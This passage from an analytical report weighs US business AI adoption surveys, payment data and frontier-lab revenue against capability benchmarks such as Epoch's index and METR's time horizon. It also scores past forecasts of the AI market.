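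| McKinsey (2026, worldwide) | The organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | nearly 90% of respondents |

Two of these sources have published figures for October 2026. The Census rate was 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the whole series. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives Ramp's October rate as 56.8%. Since November 2025, Ramp's rate has risen by 12 percentage points, or 26%, and the Census rate by 8 points, or 45%.

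### Two changes to the Census question

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) explains that this wording was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. The bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". The share of businesses reporting AI use rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November, according to EIG, a think tank. Under the old wording it had been rising by 3.9 percentage points a year, or about 0.7 points in two months, so about nine-tenths of the 7.3-point jump came from the new question.

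The bureau changed the question after interviewing respondents. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's explanation that some respondents thought the old question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no and then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Ramp had criticised the old question for almost a year and had an interest in doing so, since its own index was much higher, but the interviews support its criticism.

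The new wording starts a new series. A Census economist who worked on the survey told Ramp that they had opposed the change because the bureau would lose the ability to track growth since 2023. The bureau can't easily join the two series, because the government shutdown stopped the survey from early October to mid-November and the old and new questions have no period in common.

The jump also varied between industries, so a single correction for the whole economy would not suit every industry. In professional services the rate rose by 10.6 points, or 47%. In manufacturing it rose by only 7.5 points, from about 5% to about 12%, but that was an increase of 159%. Presumably many factories already used AI in their offices and had correctly answered no when asked about production. Joining the two series would make it look as if AI had suddenly spread through manufacturing.

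The error would be larger still for firms with at least 250 employees. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts their adoption rate at about 12% in September 2025, about 30% in February 2026 and 40.7% in October 2026. Adoption appears to more than triple in 13 months if answers to the old and new questions are compared, but it grew by about a third in eight months on the new question alone.

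In October 2026 the bureau reworded the question again because of the president's order on the term "artificial intelligence". It now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The reported rate of use was 24.6% in the last survey with the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two with the new one. The rate had been rising by about 0.3 points per survey, but it had fallen by more than a point between two surveys in early 2026, so the 0.4-point dip is little evidence that the new name changed the answers.

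More respondents may be confused, however. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% answered "do not know". The share was 10–11% in late 2025, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase. The bureau includes these firms in the total when it calculates percentages, and without them the latest adoption rate would be about 29%.

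The second rewording also changed the examples in the question from ones such as machine learning and voice recognition to ones such as coding, marketing and customer service, which more managers will recognise as things their own firm does. The new examples may have led some firms to answer yes while the new name led others to answer "do not know", so the rate could have stayed steady because the two effects cancelled out.

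### One large firm among ten

Suppose an economy has ten firms. Nine have 10 employees each and the tenth has 210. Only the large firm uses AI, and 60 of its employees work with it.

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 1 ÷ 10 | 10% |
| Employees whose firm uses AI | 210 ÷ 300 | 70% |
| Employees who use AI themselves | 60 ÷ 300 | 20% |

The Census Bureau's main rate corresponds to the first row, the Atlanta Fed's to the second and the worker survey's to the third. The real economy is almost as lopsided as the example. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI more than smaller firms do.

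Allen thinks the rates disagree mainly because of differences like these in what each survey counts and samples. The differences certainly matter, but weighting by employment closes only a small part of the largest gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, calculates the rate with and without employment weights from the same answers, collected between November 2025 and January 2026. It finds that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and the Atlanta Fed's 78%. No set of weights could account for the rest, since even among the largest firms in the Census survey, only 37% reported using AI in spring 2026. The Atlanta Fed's rate is also high without weighting, at 69%.

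Most of the gap must therefore come from who answers and what they are asked. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and image processing. A manufacturer with robots on its production line can count as an adopter even if nobody there has used a chatbot. When Allen counts only large language models, the 78% drops to 54%. Allen adds that executives may face pressure to report AI use as an efficiency initiative, which could raise the reported rate.

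The Census rate is probably still too low. In the same working paper, 23% of firms had workers who used AI in their tasks, while 18% used it in a business function. Some managers evidently know that their staff use AI but do not count it as use by the business.

The survey of workers gives another reason to think so. Weighted by employment, the 23% becomes 41%, the same as the share of workers who say they use generative AI. The Census figure should be well above the workers' figure, as 70% is above 20% in the example, because it includes every employee of a firm where anyone uses AI. Either many workers use AI without the person who fills in the Census form knowing, or workers overstate their use.

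### Who is in the sample

The Census Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses every year and surveys about 200,000 of them every two weeks (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). Answering is voluntary, and at the end of 2025 about 20,000 businesses, or one in ten, replied each time. The bureau adjusts for differences in response between states, industries and sizes of firm, but it can't adjust for other differences between firms that reply and those that don't. These probably matter less than they would in a survey about AI, because most of the 24 questions are about things like demand and hiring, so an interest in AI gives a firm little reason to reply.

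McKinsey's 1,719 respondents are a very different group, with 36% working at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which does not correct for the size of the organisations. The "nearly nine in ten" figure is best read as applying to large companies, and a large company needs to use AI in only one function to count.

Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 businesses, but all of them are Ramp customers. Companies that choose a relatively new supplier of cards and payment software are probably younger and more interested in technology than most. Others often quote the index without this qualification. For example, FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, cites the index as showing that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September.

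UK statisticians have cited business surveys in which more than a third of firms with ten or more employees were adopting AI in 2026, according to City AM's *Digital investment nearly doubles since 2019 yet AI’s growth contributions questioned*. The US rate is 25% and includes smaller firms, but this difference in coverage explains very little of the gap. In Willison's averages, 23% of US firms with one to four employees use AI, compared with 22% of those with 10 to 19 and 24% of those with 20 to 49, so dropping the smallest firms would leave the US rate at roughly 25%. British firms may use more AI, or the British survey questions may count more things as adoption.

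### Paying for AI and using it

A firm enters Ramp's index only if it pays for AI through Ramp during the month. The index leaves out free tools, AI features inside other software, and anything the firm buys with another card or bank account. For example, only 4.3% of Ramp's customers paid Google for AI in December 2025, but Ramp acknowledges that it probably misses many firms that get Google's Gemini with their office software.

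All these omissions lower Ramp's rate, yet it is more than twice the Census rate, so other differences between the two must outweigh them. One is the type of firm that uses Ramp. Another is that Ramp counts a firm as an adopter for a single $20 subscription on a company card, even if the owner would answer no to the Census Bureau's survey.

A payment also shows that a firm bought AI but not that anyone used it, and an index can keep counting firms that have stopped paying. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI Use by Small Businesses* separates "adopters", which have ever paid for AI, from "users", which pay during a given period. Suppose that, in a group of 100 firms, five pay for AI for the first time each month and cancel after three months. After a year, there are 60 adopters but only 15 users in the latest month. The number of adopters can never fall, so forecasters should not treat a rise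 in adopters as evidence that customers keep paying.

Payment indices have breaks in their series too. Ramp changed how it tracks AI vendors when it launched a new version of its index in 2026. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) gave a rate of 50.4% for March, and TechInformed reported 56% for July. Some of that increase may come from the new method.

### How heavily adopters use AI

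The 41% of workers who use generative AI for their jobs include people who use it as rarely as once a month. Allen reports that 35% of workers had used it in the previous week and 12% used it every day. All three shares grew by about a third in a year, so daily users remained 29% of all users. By this measure, more people used AI in 2025, but the typical user did not use it more often.

Executives also use AI lightly. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI and more than two-thirds of executives used it regularly, but executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week.

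Firms that use AI often use it for only a few activities. The Census working paper covers 15 business functions, such as marketing, finance and customer service. Of the firms that use AI, 57% use it in three functions or fewer. Sales and marketing is the most common function, at 52%.

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that adoption is growing rapidly, but that most firms use AI "not very intensively or at all". This fits the Census figures at the time, when about 21% of firms reported using AI and most of those firms probably used it for only a few functions.

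Payment data show that firms' use of AI is uneven. In October 2026 the median firm on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI, roughly the price of one cheap subscription. A firm in the top 10% spent $801 per employee, and one in the top 1% spent $10,200. According to Kharazian, the top 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and many of these businesses are venture-backed technology or finance companies.

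Spending per employee can also rank firms of different sizes in the opposite order from adoption rates. Large firms have the highest adoption rates in the Census data, but in Ramp's summer data, businesses with fewer than 25 employees spent $23 per employee a month on AI, while those with 100 or more spent $3. A large firm can count as an adopter because one department uses AI, and its spending is then divided among thousands of people who may never use it.

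### Growth that an adoption rate can't show

An adoption rate cannot go above 100%, so its growth has to slow as it gets close, even if firms use much more AI every year. The following numbers are invented, and all the firms are the same size:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 50% | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Monthly spending per employee at firms using AI | $10 | $20 | $50 | $120 |
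| Average across all firms | $5 | $16 | $47.50 | $117.60 |

Between years 3 and 4, the adoption rate grows by 3% and average spending grows 2.5-fold. A forecaster who saw only the adoption rate would think the market had almost stopped growing.

Something similar seems to have happened among Ramp's customers during 2026. Between July and October the adoption rate rose only from 56% to 56.8%. Over roughly the same period, median spending per employee rose from $12 to $16.32, and spending in the top 1% rose from $7,401 to $10,200, both increases of more than a third. Additional purchases often leave the adoption rate unchanged, because a firm that adds a second supplier spends more but still counts as one adopter. In October 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, so at least 28.6% paid both (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8).

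Ramp has shifted its attention to spending per employee because, according to its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%". Ramp's own index does not support that, since its growth has slowed at well under 60%. A better reason for the shift is that the share of businesses paying for AI may never reach 100%, because some will manage with free tools or the AI in software they already have. Growth in that share can therefore slow long before every firm uses AI.

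Spending per worker is also a flawed measure because prices change. Developers charge business customers mostly by the token, a piece of text that is usually shorter than a word. Kharazian reports that the average price of a token fell 21% in October, while spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If the price fell equally at both, customers used about 28% more tokens in a month (1.01 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.28) while spending about 1% more. Some of the fall may reflect customers moving to cheaper models, in which case the extra tokens are worth less than the old ones.

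Counting tokens avoids the price problem and also shows when firms use AI. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, finds that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% at the end of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. If use were spread evenly over the week, Sunday's share would be 14%. Kharazian infers that employees still start and supervise most AI work. That is probably right, but the weekly pattern is not conclusive, because a customer service agent that works entirely on its own would also use fewer tokens on Sundays if fewer customers wrote in.

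More tokens do not necessarily mean more work done. A model that makes five attempts at a task uses roughly five times as many tokens as one that succeeds the first time, but the buyer gets the same result.

Hours of use have the opposite problem, because they may fall as AI takes over more of the work. An executive who spends an hour writing a report with a chatbot adds an hour to the survey total. If an AI agent later writes the same report after five minutes of instructions, measured use for that report falls by more than 90%. Hours were a reasonable measure when people used AI mainly by typing questions into it, but they will understate the growth in use as more firms adopt agents.

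## Which of these figures have followed AI capabilities

Revenue, capital expenditure, adoption rates and Gartner's total measure money or users, not what AI systems can do. One of them could still be a useful guide to capabilities if it has sped up and slowed down when capabilities did. Two measures of capabilities, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, go back far enough to check this.

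### Two measures of capabilities

Epoch AI builds its index from models' scores on dozens of benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so forecasters can use points gained per year but not percentage growth. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

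METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That is how long a person would need for such a task, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

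Both measures have weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that both sped up with reasoning models, but warned that the evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. METR's results also depend on its choice of tasks. In January METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023 on its old set of tasks and every 131 days on a larger set, which is 4.6-fold and 7-fold growth a year respectively. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

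Equal multiples of time also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

By May 2026 METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks. It has since added longer ones, but the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update found that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length now doubles every 3.6 months.

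### The figures side by side

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best model | 126.2 (March 2023) | 162.5 (June 2026) | 11 points |
| METR's 50% time horizon, best model | 4 hours 49 minutes (November 2025) | about 40 hours (autumn 2026) | about 10-fold |
| Run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $2.1 billion (start of 2024) | $105 billion (August 2026) | 4.5-fold |
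| Capital expenditure of the four largest hyperscalers | about $250 billion (2024) | $720–740 billion (2026, planned) | 1.7-fold |
| US firms using AI (Census Bureau) | 17.3% (November 2025) | 25.0% (October 2026) | 1.5-fold |
| Ramp customers paying for AI | 45% (November 2025) | 56.8% (October 2026) | 1.3-fold |
| Gartner's total (May edition) | $1,765 billion (2025) | $2,596 billion (2026) | 1.5-fold |

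Every row goes up, but this is weak evidence of a connection, because any two series that rise for three years will look related. Speeding up or slowing down at the same time would be stronger evidence, though even matching dates would not prove that better models caused the spending. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for computing, and computing produces better AI, so the influence runs in both directions.

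Revenue is the only economic series in the table that has grown several-fold a year, as the time horizon has, but it has not moved in step with benchmarks. Ajeya Cotra, who scores her own forecasts in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, predicted in December 2024 that the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would grow from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion in a year. It reached $30.5 billion, even though progress on almost every benchmark was slower than she predicted. Her starting figure may have been too low. A friend of hers put it at $6.4 billion, but applying her growth rate to that gives $24 billion, which is still an underestimate.

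Her middle forecasts for the end of 2026 were a revenue run rate of $110 billion, a time horizon of 24 hours and an index score of 169. Revenue and the time horizon have both passed her forecasts, and Epoch AI's trend line for the index reaches 169.9 on 31 December. In both years revenue beat her forecast, but the broad benchmarks did not.

### Coding agents in late 2025

You and Bye link the 2026 revenue surge to coding agents, which they think became good enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

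The two capability measures differ on how big an advance that model was. On Epoch AI's index it scored 150.0, the same as GPT-5 three months earlier and three points below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released the week before. METR gave it the longest time horizon of any model up to then, twice GPT-5's. The index averages over many subjects, but customers were paying for one particular skill, which METR measures more directly, so METR's results showed a change that the index missed. This is only one episode, though, and Anthropic's revenue had already grown ninefold during 2025.

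The other economic series are of little use for tracking AI capabilities. The Census Bureau's adoption rate jumped in the same month, but mostly because of its new question. Gartner cut its estimate of 2026 spending on generative AI models by 13% between May and July 2026, while the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $55 billion in March to $105 billion in August.

### OpenAI's flat autumn

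OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini 2026). Revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore 2026) quotes insiders who blame the flat run rate on customers who have not raised their spending.

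OpenAI's models kept improving, and GPT-6.2 Astra shares the top of Epoch AI's index with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Neither met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Several early testers also disliked GPT-6.2. Customers may have been responding to a difference in quality that the index doesn't capture, in which case flat revenue was a better guide than the index.

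Competition is another explanation. Forlini reports that Google's Neon model has been gaining market share since late November and that early users liked Amazon's Ergo. Neon's gains came too late to explain October, but Anthropic was already taking business customers by then. Falling prices matter too. Ramp's figures imply that its customers used about 28% more tokens in October while their spending at OpenAI rose 2%. One company's revenue can therefore stop growing while its models improve and people use them more.

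### Strong models with little revenue

Chinese developers show most clearly that good models don't guarantee revenue. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 146 on Epoch AI's index in November 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. OpenAI had a revenue run rate of $13 billion by August 2025. Moonshot's was below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026, as was that of every other dedicated developer outside the top two.

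The gap in capabilities is much smaller than the gap in revenue. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, scored 157, a score that American models had passed by March. AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, cites an analysis that puts Chinese models about seven months behind.

The price customers will pay for a model seems to depend on how far ahead it is of free or cheap alternatives. Many Chinese models have open weights, so their developers can't charge much more than the cost of running them. If the leading American models stopped improving and the open ones caught up, revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic could fall without capabilities getting worse.

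### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Agents went from failing almost every project to completing two in five, a 16-fold rise in 13 months. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew roughly fourfold between the start of 2026 and October. The 16-fold figure exaggerates the contrast because the starting score was so low.

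Public revenue figures can't yet reflect the latest jump in the score, because Fable 5.2 came out in November and no public accounts cover the months since. Firms also have to find suitable work for it and learn to check the results before they spend more. If scores like these do lead to spending, the increase would first appear in Anthropic's accounts for early 2027. The score is closer to a measure of paid work than most benchmarks are, but two dates are too few to show whether revenue follows it.

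### Better models or wider use

You and Bye ask whether revenue has grown because models got better or because existing models reached more users. The answer matters because growth from new users slows after a few years, once most potential users have signed up, while better models can keep creating new uses. You and Bye think both have played a large part. They expect that if models stopped improving now, revenue would still grow for a while as more people found uses for them.

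The cautious reading is that frontier AI revenue grows in steps. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then took it to a run rate of $1 billion during 2023, and growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have been another such step, with a similar slowdown to follow. Alternatively, new steps may keep arriving quickly enough that total growth never slows. You and Bye calculate that tripling every year would bring AI revenue to the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but it means that either growth slows within that time or AI transforms the economy.

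The autumn figures suggest that revenue grows in steps. Combined revenue grew at an annual rate of about 7.5-fold until August and about threefold after that, although more capable models kept coming out. The slowdown would make sense if coding agents had already reached most of the software firms that were quick to buy them, and newer models had not yet opened up an equally large use.

The AI adoption rate in Ramp's data hardly changed between July and October, while median spending per employee rose by more than a third. Most of the growth among Ramp's customers therefore came from firms that were already paying for AI. Those firms may have bought more because models improved, or because staff were still learning to use what they had.

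OpenAI's revenue in autumn 2026 suggests that the spread of existing models is not enough on its own to drive growth. Only 12% of American workers used generative AI every day in late 2025, so the company had plenty of room to grow without better models. Yet its run rate did not rise in October or November 2026. Some of the growth in use may have gone to its competitors, so the combined series is a better test than either company's alone. The evidence leans towards better models as the main cause of the 2026 surge, but it rests on one or two episodes.

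### A revenue model of automated coding

AI Futures Project uses revenue to forecast when AI will automate programming. Its milestone, the Automated Coder, is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the group added a method with three steps:

1. Fit a curve that links the leading developer's annualized revenue to Epoch AI's index. The group finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points.
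2. Guess how much revenue that company will have when it reaches the milestone.
3. Read off the index score at that revenue, and use a separate model of AI progress to estimate when the best model will reach it.

Revenue = R₀ × 10^(p ÷ 15), where R₀ is revenue today and p is the number of points the index gains. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion when the index stood at about 161. If the milestone came at $650 billion, an invented figure, the index would have to reach 176, which would take one year at the group's estimate of 15 points a year. Doubling the milestone to $1.3 trillion would add 4.5 points, or less than four months, so a poor guess about the revenue needed would change the forecast date only a little.

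It is more sensitive to the link between revenue and the index, and that link has not been stable. This table applies the group's method to the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Period | Points gained by the best model | Growth in combined run rate | Points per tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 16.5 | 3.1-fold | 34 |
| 2025 | 12.4 | 4.6-fold | 19 |
| January to August 2026 | 7.4 | 3.5-fold | 14 |

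Each point on the index came with much more revenue growth in 2026 than in 2024. Measurement error explains some of this, since GPT-4's score could plausibly be from 121 to 130. But even if it were 130, the index would have risen 26 points for each tenfold growth in revenue in 2024. The group's figure of 15 points per tenfold growth fits Anthropic better, because Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year while the index rose about 15 points a year.

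The group knows that the link is loose, because revenue also depends on how much computing a developer devotes to customers and on its profit margin. It therefore assumes growth of five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold. In the example, that moves the milestone from 12 months away to 14 to 17 months away.

The group gives revenue less weight than coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. It thinks the uplift at the milestone is easier to guess than the revenue. One of its forecasters estimates that engineers now work twice as fast with AI as without it, that this gain doubles every five months, and that the milestone comes when they work 20 times as fast. The gain, which is the speed multiple minus one, would have to grow from 1 to 19. That is 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The group's full model reaches the milestone sooner, partly because it includes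 AI speeding up AI research.

Forecasts based on uplift, revenue and METR's time horizon all give similar dates, which the forecasters find "somewhat encouraging". The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three methods rely on the same model of how fast capabilities grow. The forecasters also concede that they may have unintentionally chosen estimates that matched what they already believed.

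Fast revenue growth has not changed AI Futures Project's forecasts much. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his middle estimate for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update made only slight changes, although the combined run rate had nearly doubled between the two updates.

Some readers of the August update would give revenue even less weight. One commenter on the AI Futures Project post argues that competition can hold revenue down while capabilities rise, and the Chinese developers are a good example. Another argues that much AI revenue comes from company trials and from computing commitments that suppliers finance, so it could keep rising while capabilities stand still. The point about commitments applies more to chipmakers and cloud companies, because computing is a cost for AI developers. The point about trials applies to AI developers too,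 and many of their largest customers are start-ups that depend on investors' money.

### Prices, restricted releases and use inside laboratories

Price changes can raise or lower revenue without any change in what models can do. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. The two perform about equally on one index of general ability, and Astra uses fewer tokens, but not few enough to offset its higher price. If Astra used 30% fewer tokens, a customer who switched from Sol would pay 75% more for similar results (0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75).

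Over longer periods, prices fall steeply. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance drops 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At the 9-fold rate, a customer who does the same work next year with the cheapest capable model will pay 89% less. Revenue grows only because customers use models for much more work or choose newer, more expensive ones.

Revenue doesn't include the value people get from free use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they pay for it, up 54% from the previous year.

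Developers also have capabilities before they sell them. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company gave it to selected organizations on 7 April and launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for everyone on 9 June. For three and a half months, Anthropic had a capability that most customers couldn't buy. Epoch AI's index also lagged, because its frontier didn't reach Fable 5's score until June.

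When a laboratory uses its own models, the value doesn't appear in revenue because nothing is sold. Epoch AI tried to measure this value from the public code of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, using AI models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the 41 main contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less.

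Surveys of staff suggest a larger change but are less reliable. The median heavy user at Anthropic reported working 1.25 times as fast in September 2025, and the average in an April 2026 survey was 4 times. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. If a laboratory's best models mainly speed up its own research, capabilities could improve quickly for months before revenue reflects the improvement.

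### Ranking the indicators

The order below reflects how much each economic indicator reveals about capabilities. The last column shows how early it does so.

| Rank | Indicator | What it reveals | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Whether customers will pay more for newer models | Within a few months of a release |
| 2 | Spending per employee at firms that already pay for AI | Whether existing users are giving AI more work | Within a few months of a release |
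| 3 | Capital expenditure | How much computing executives expect to need | Up to two years before the revenue |
| 4 | Adoption rates | How widely people use AI, whatever its quality | Months or years after a release |
| 5 | Gartner's total | How much money goes on products with AI in them | No consistent lead or lag |

Combined revenue comes first because it responded most clearly to an advance in capabilities and Anthropic's audited accounts now support part of it. It still doesn't count customers who switch to Google or an open model.

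Spending per employee ranks just below revenue, though it may more clearly separate the effect of better models from that of wider use. It ranks lower because the best series covers only Ramp's customers and because falling prices can hide growth in use.

Capital expenditure changes earliest, but it is a weaker guide to capabilities. It reflects executives' expectations of future demand, and better methods have recently contributed more to capabilities than extra computing has. In 2026 spending was also partly a response to AI revenue, which had begun growing rapidly before the four hyperscalers raised their spending plans.

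Adoption rates rank low as a measure of AI capabilities because a firm that used a weak chatbot in 2024 and a strong agent in 2026 counts as one adopter in both years. They are better evidence of how much further AI can spread.

Gartner's total ranks last because its spending on hardware, services and ordinary software is much larger than the part that depends on what models can do. If spending on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models rose from $30 billion to $90 billion and nothing else changed, Gartner's November total for 2026 would rise by about 2%.

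## Using the figures in a forecast

Forecasts of the AI economy predate ChatGPT, and enough of them have reached their target dates to show which mistakes are common. Market-size forecasts often cannot be scored because the scope of the market changes before the target year. Forecasts of AI developers' revenue have mostly been too low.

### Market-size forecasts from before ChatGPT

In early 2021 IDC forecast that the AI market would grow from $327.5 billion that year to $554.3 billion in 2024. ArnoldIT's blog post *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) mocked the precision of these numbers, given that nobody had an exact definition of AI.

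IDC's later figure of $307 billion for 2025, with growth of 29% a year, implies about $238 billion for 2024, less than half the 2021 forecast. But the two 2024 figures probably differ in scope. Software made up 88% of the market covered by the 2021 forecast, and by 2024 IDC counted software only if AI was central to the software's function.

IDC's forecast was too high for the total but much too low for hardware, the part that grew fastest. IDC expected AI hardware sales of $30.5 billion in 2024, and it later put AI servers and storage at $318 billion for 2025. Even if that market had tripled in 2025, the 2024 figure would have been more than three times the forecast.

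*Sizing The AI Software Market*, from another research firm, Forrester, at about the same time, looks far more accurate. Forrester forecast $37 billion of AI software sales by 2025, and Menlo's estimate of company spending on generative AI in 2025 is also $37 billion. Forrester argued that other analysts' numbers were too high because most software vendors were adding AI features without charging for them, and programs that companies built for their own use brought in no market revenue.

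The match is a coincidence. Forrester's two largest segments were platforms for general-purpose algorithms and data sets, at $13 billion, and specialised applications for jobs such as medical diagnosis, at almost $10 billion. Menlo's total is mostly chatbots, coding tools and access to large language models, which hardly anyone was selling when Forrester wrote. Forrester also expected growth to flatten in 2024, because AI would be in every product and vendors would no longer be able to charge extra for it. By Menlo's figures, spending on generative AI grew almost sevenfold that year.

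Gartner puts AI software in 2025 at $283 billion, more than seven times Forrester's forecast. That forecast is therefore exactly right or badly wrong, depending on whose estimate of the outcome the scorer uses.

### Forecasts of developers' revenue

In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion for the year, then growth of 2.3-fold in 2026, 2-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, which would bring it to roughly $100 billion. Epoch AI found no US company that had grown its revenue from about $10 billion to $100 billion in three years. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years. Epoch AI thought OpenAI would probably miss its projection.

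So far OpenAI is ahead of that projection. Its audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion. It has not published accounts for 2026, but press reports allow a rough estimate:

- At about $2 billion a month, it took in around $6 billion in the first quarter.
- Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, and Landymore reports growth of 50% from the second quarter, which makes the second about $6.7 billion.
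- A flat run rate of $50 billion would bring in $12.5 billion in the fourth.

The total is about $35 billion, above OpenAI's 2025 projection of $30 billion. But OpenAI is missing the later internal target that Forlini reports, so a headline about missed targets means little unless readers know which target it refers to.

Anthropic may set the precedent that Epoch AI couldn't find. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the growth of companies that sold cars, phones or groceries was a poor guide to its own. At its October run rate of $81 billion, the fourth quarter would add at least $20 billion. If its run rate averages 23% above October's level in 2027, its annual revenue will have grown from under $5 billion to about $100 billion in two years.

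In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of $110 billion for December 2026, with a 60% chance that the outcome would fall between $60 billion and $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone have since reached about $131 billion, so the outcome will almost certainly be above her median and well inside her range. She described her median as a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion. Fivefold growth would have given $152 billion, so either the multiple or the median must be a mistake.

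Her forecast of $17 billion for December 2025 was a more useful mistake. At first she thought she had misread the question as asking for revenue over the whole year. OpenAI and Anthropic earned $17.7 billion that year, so on that reading her forecast would have been nearly right.

### When Anthropic passed OpenAI

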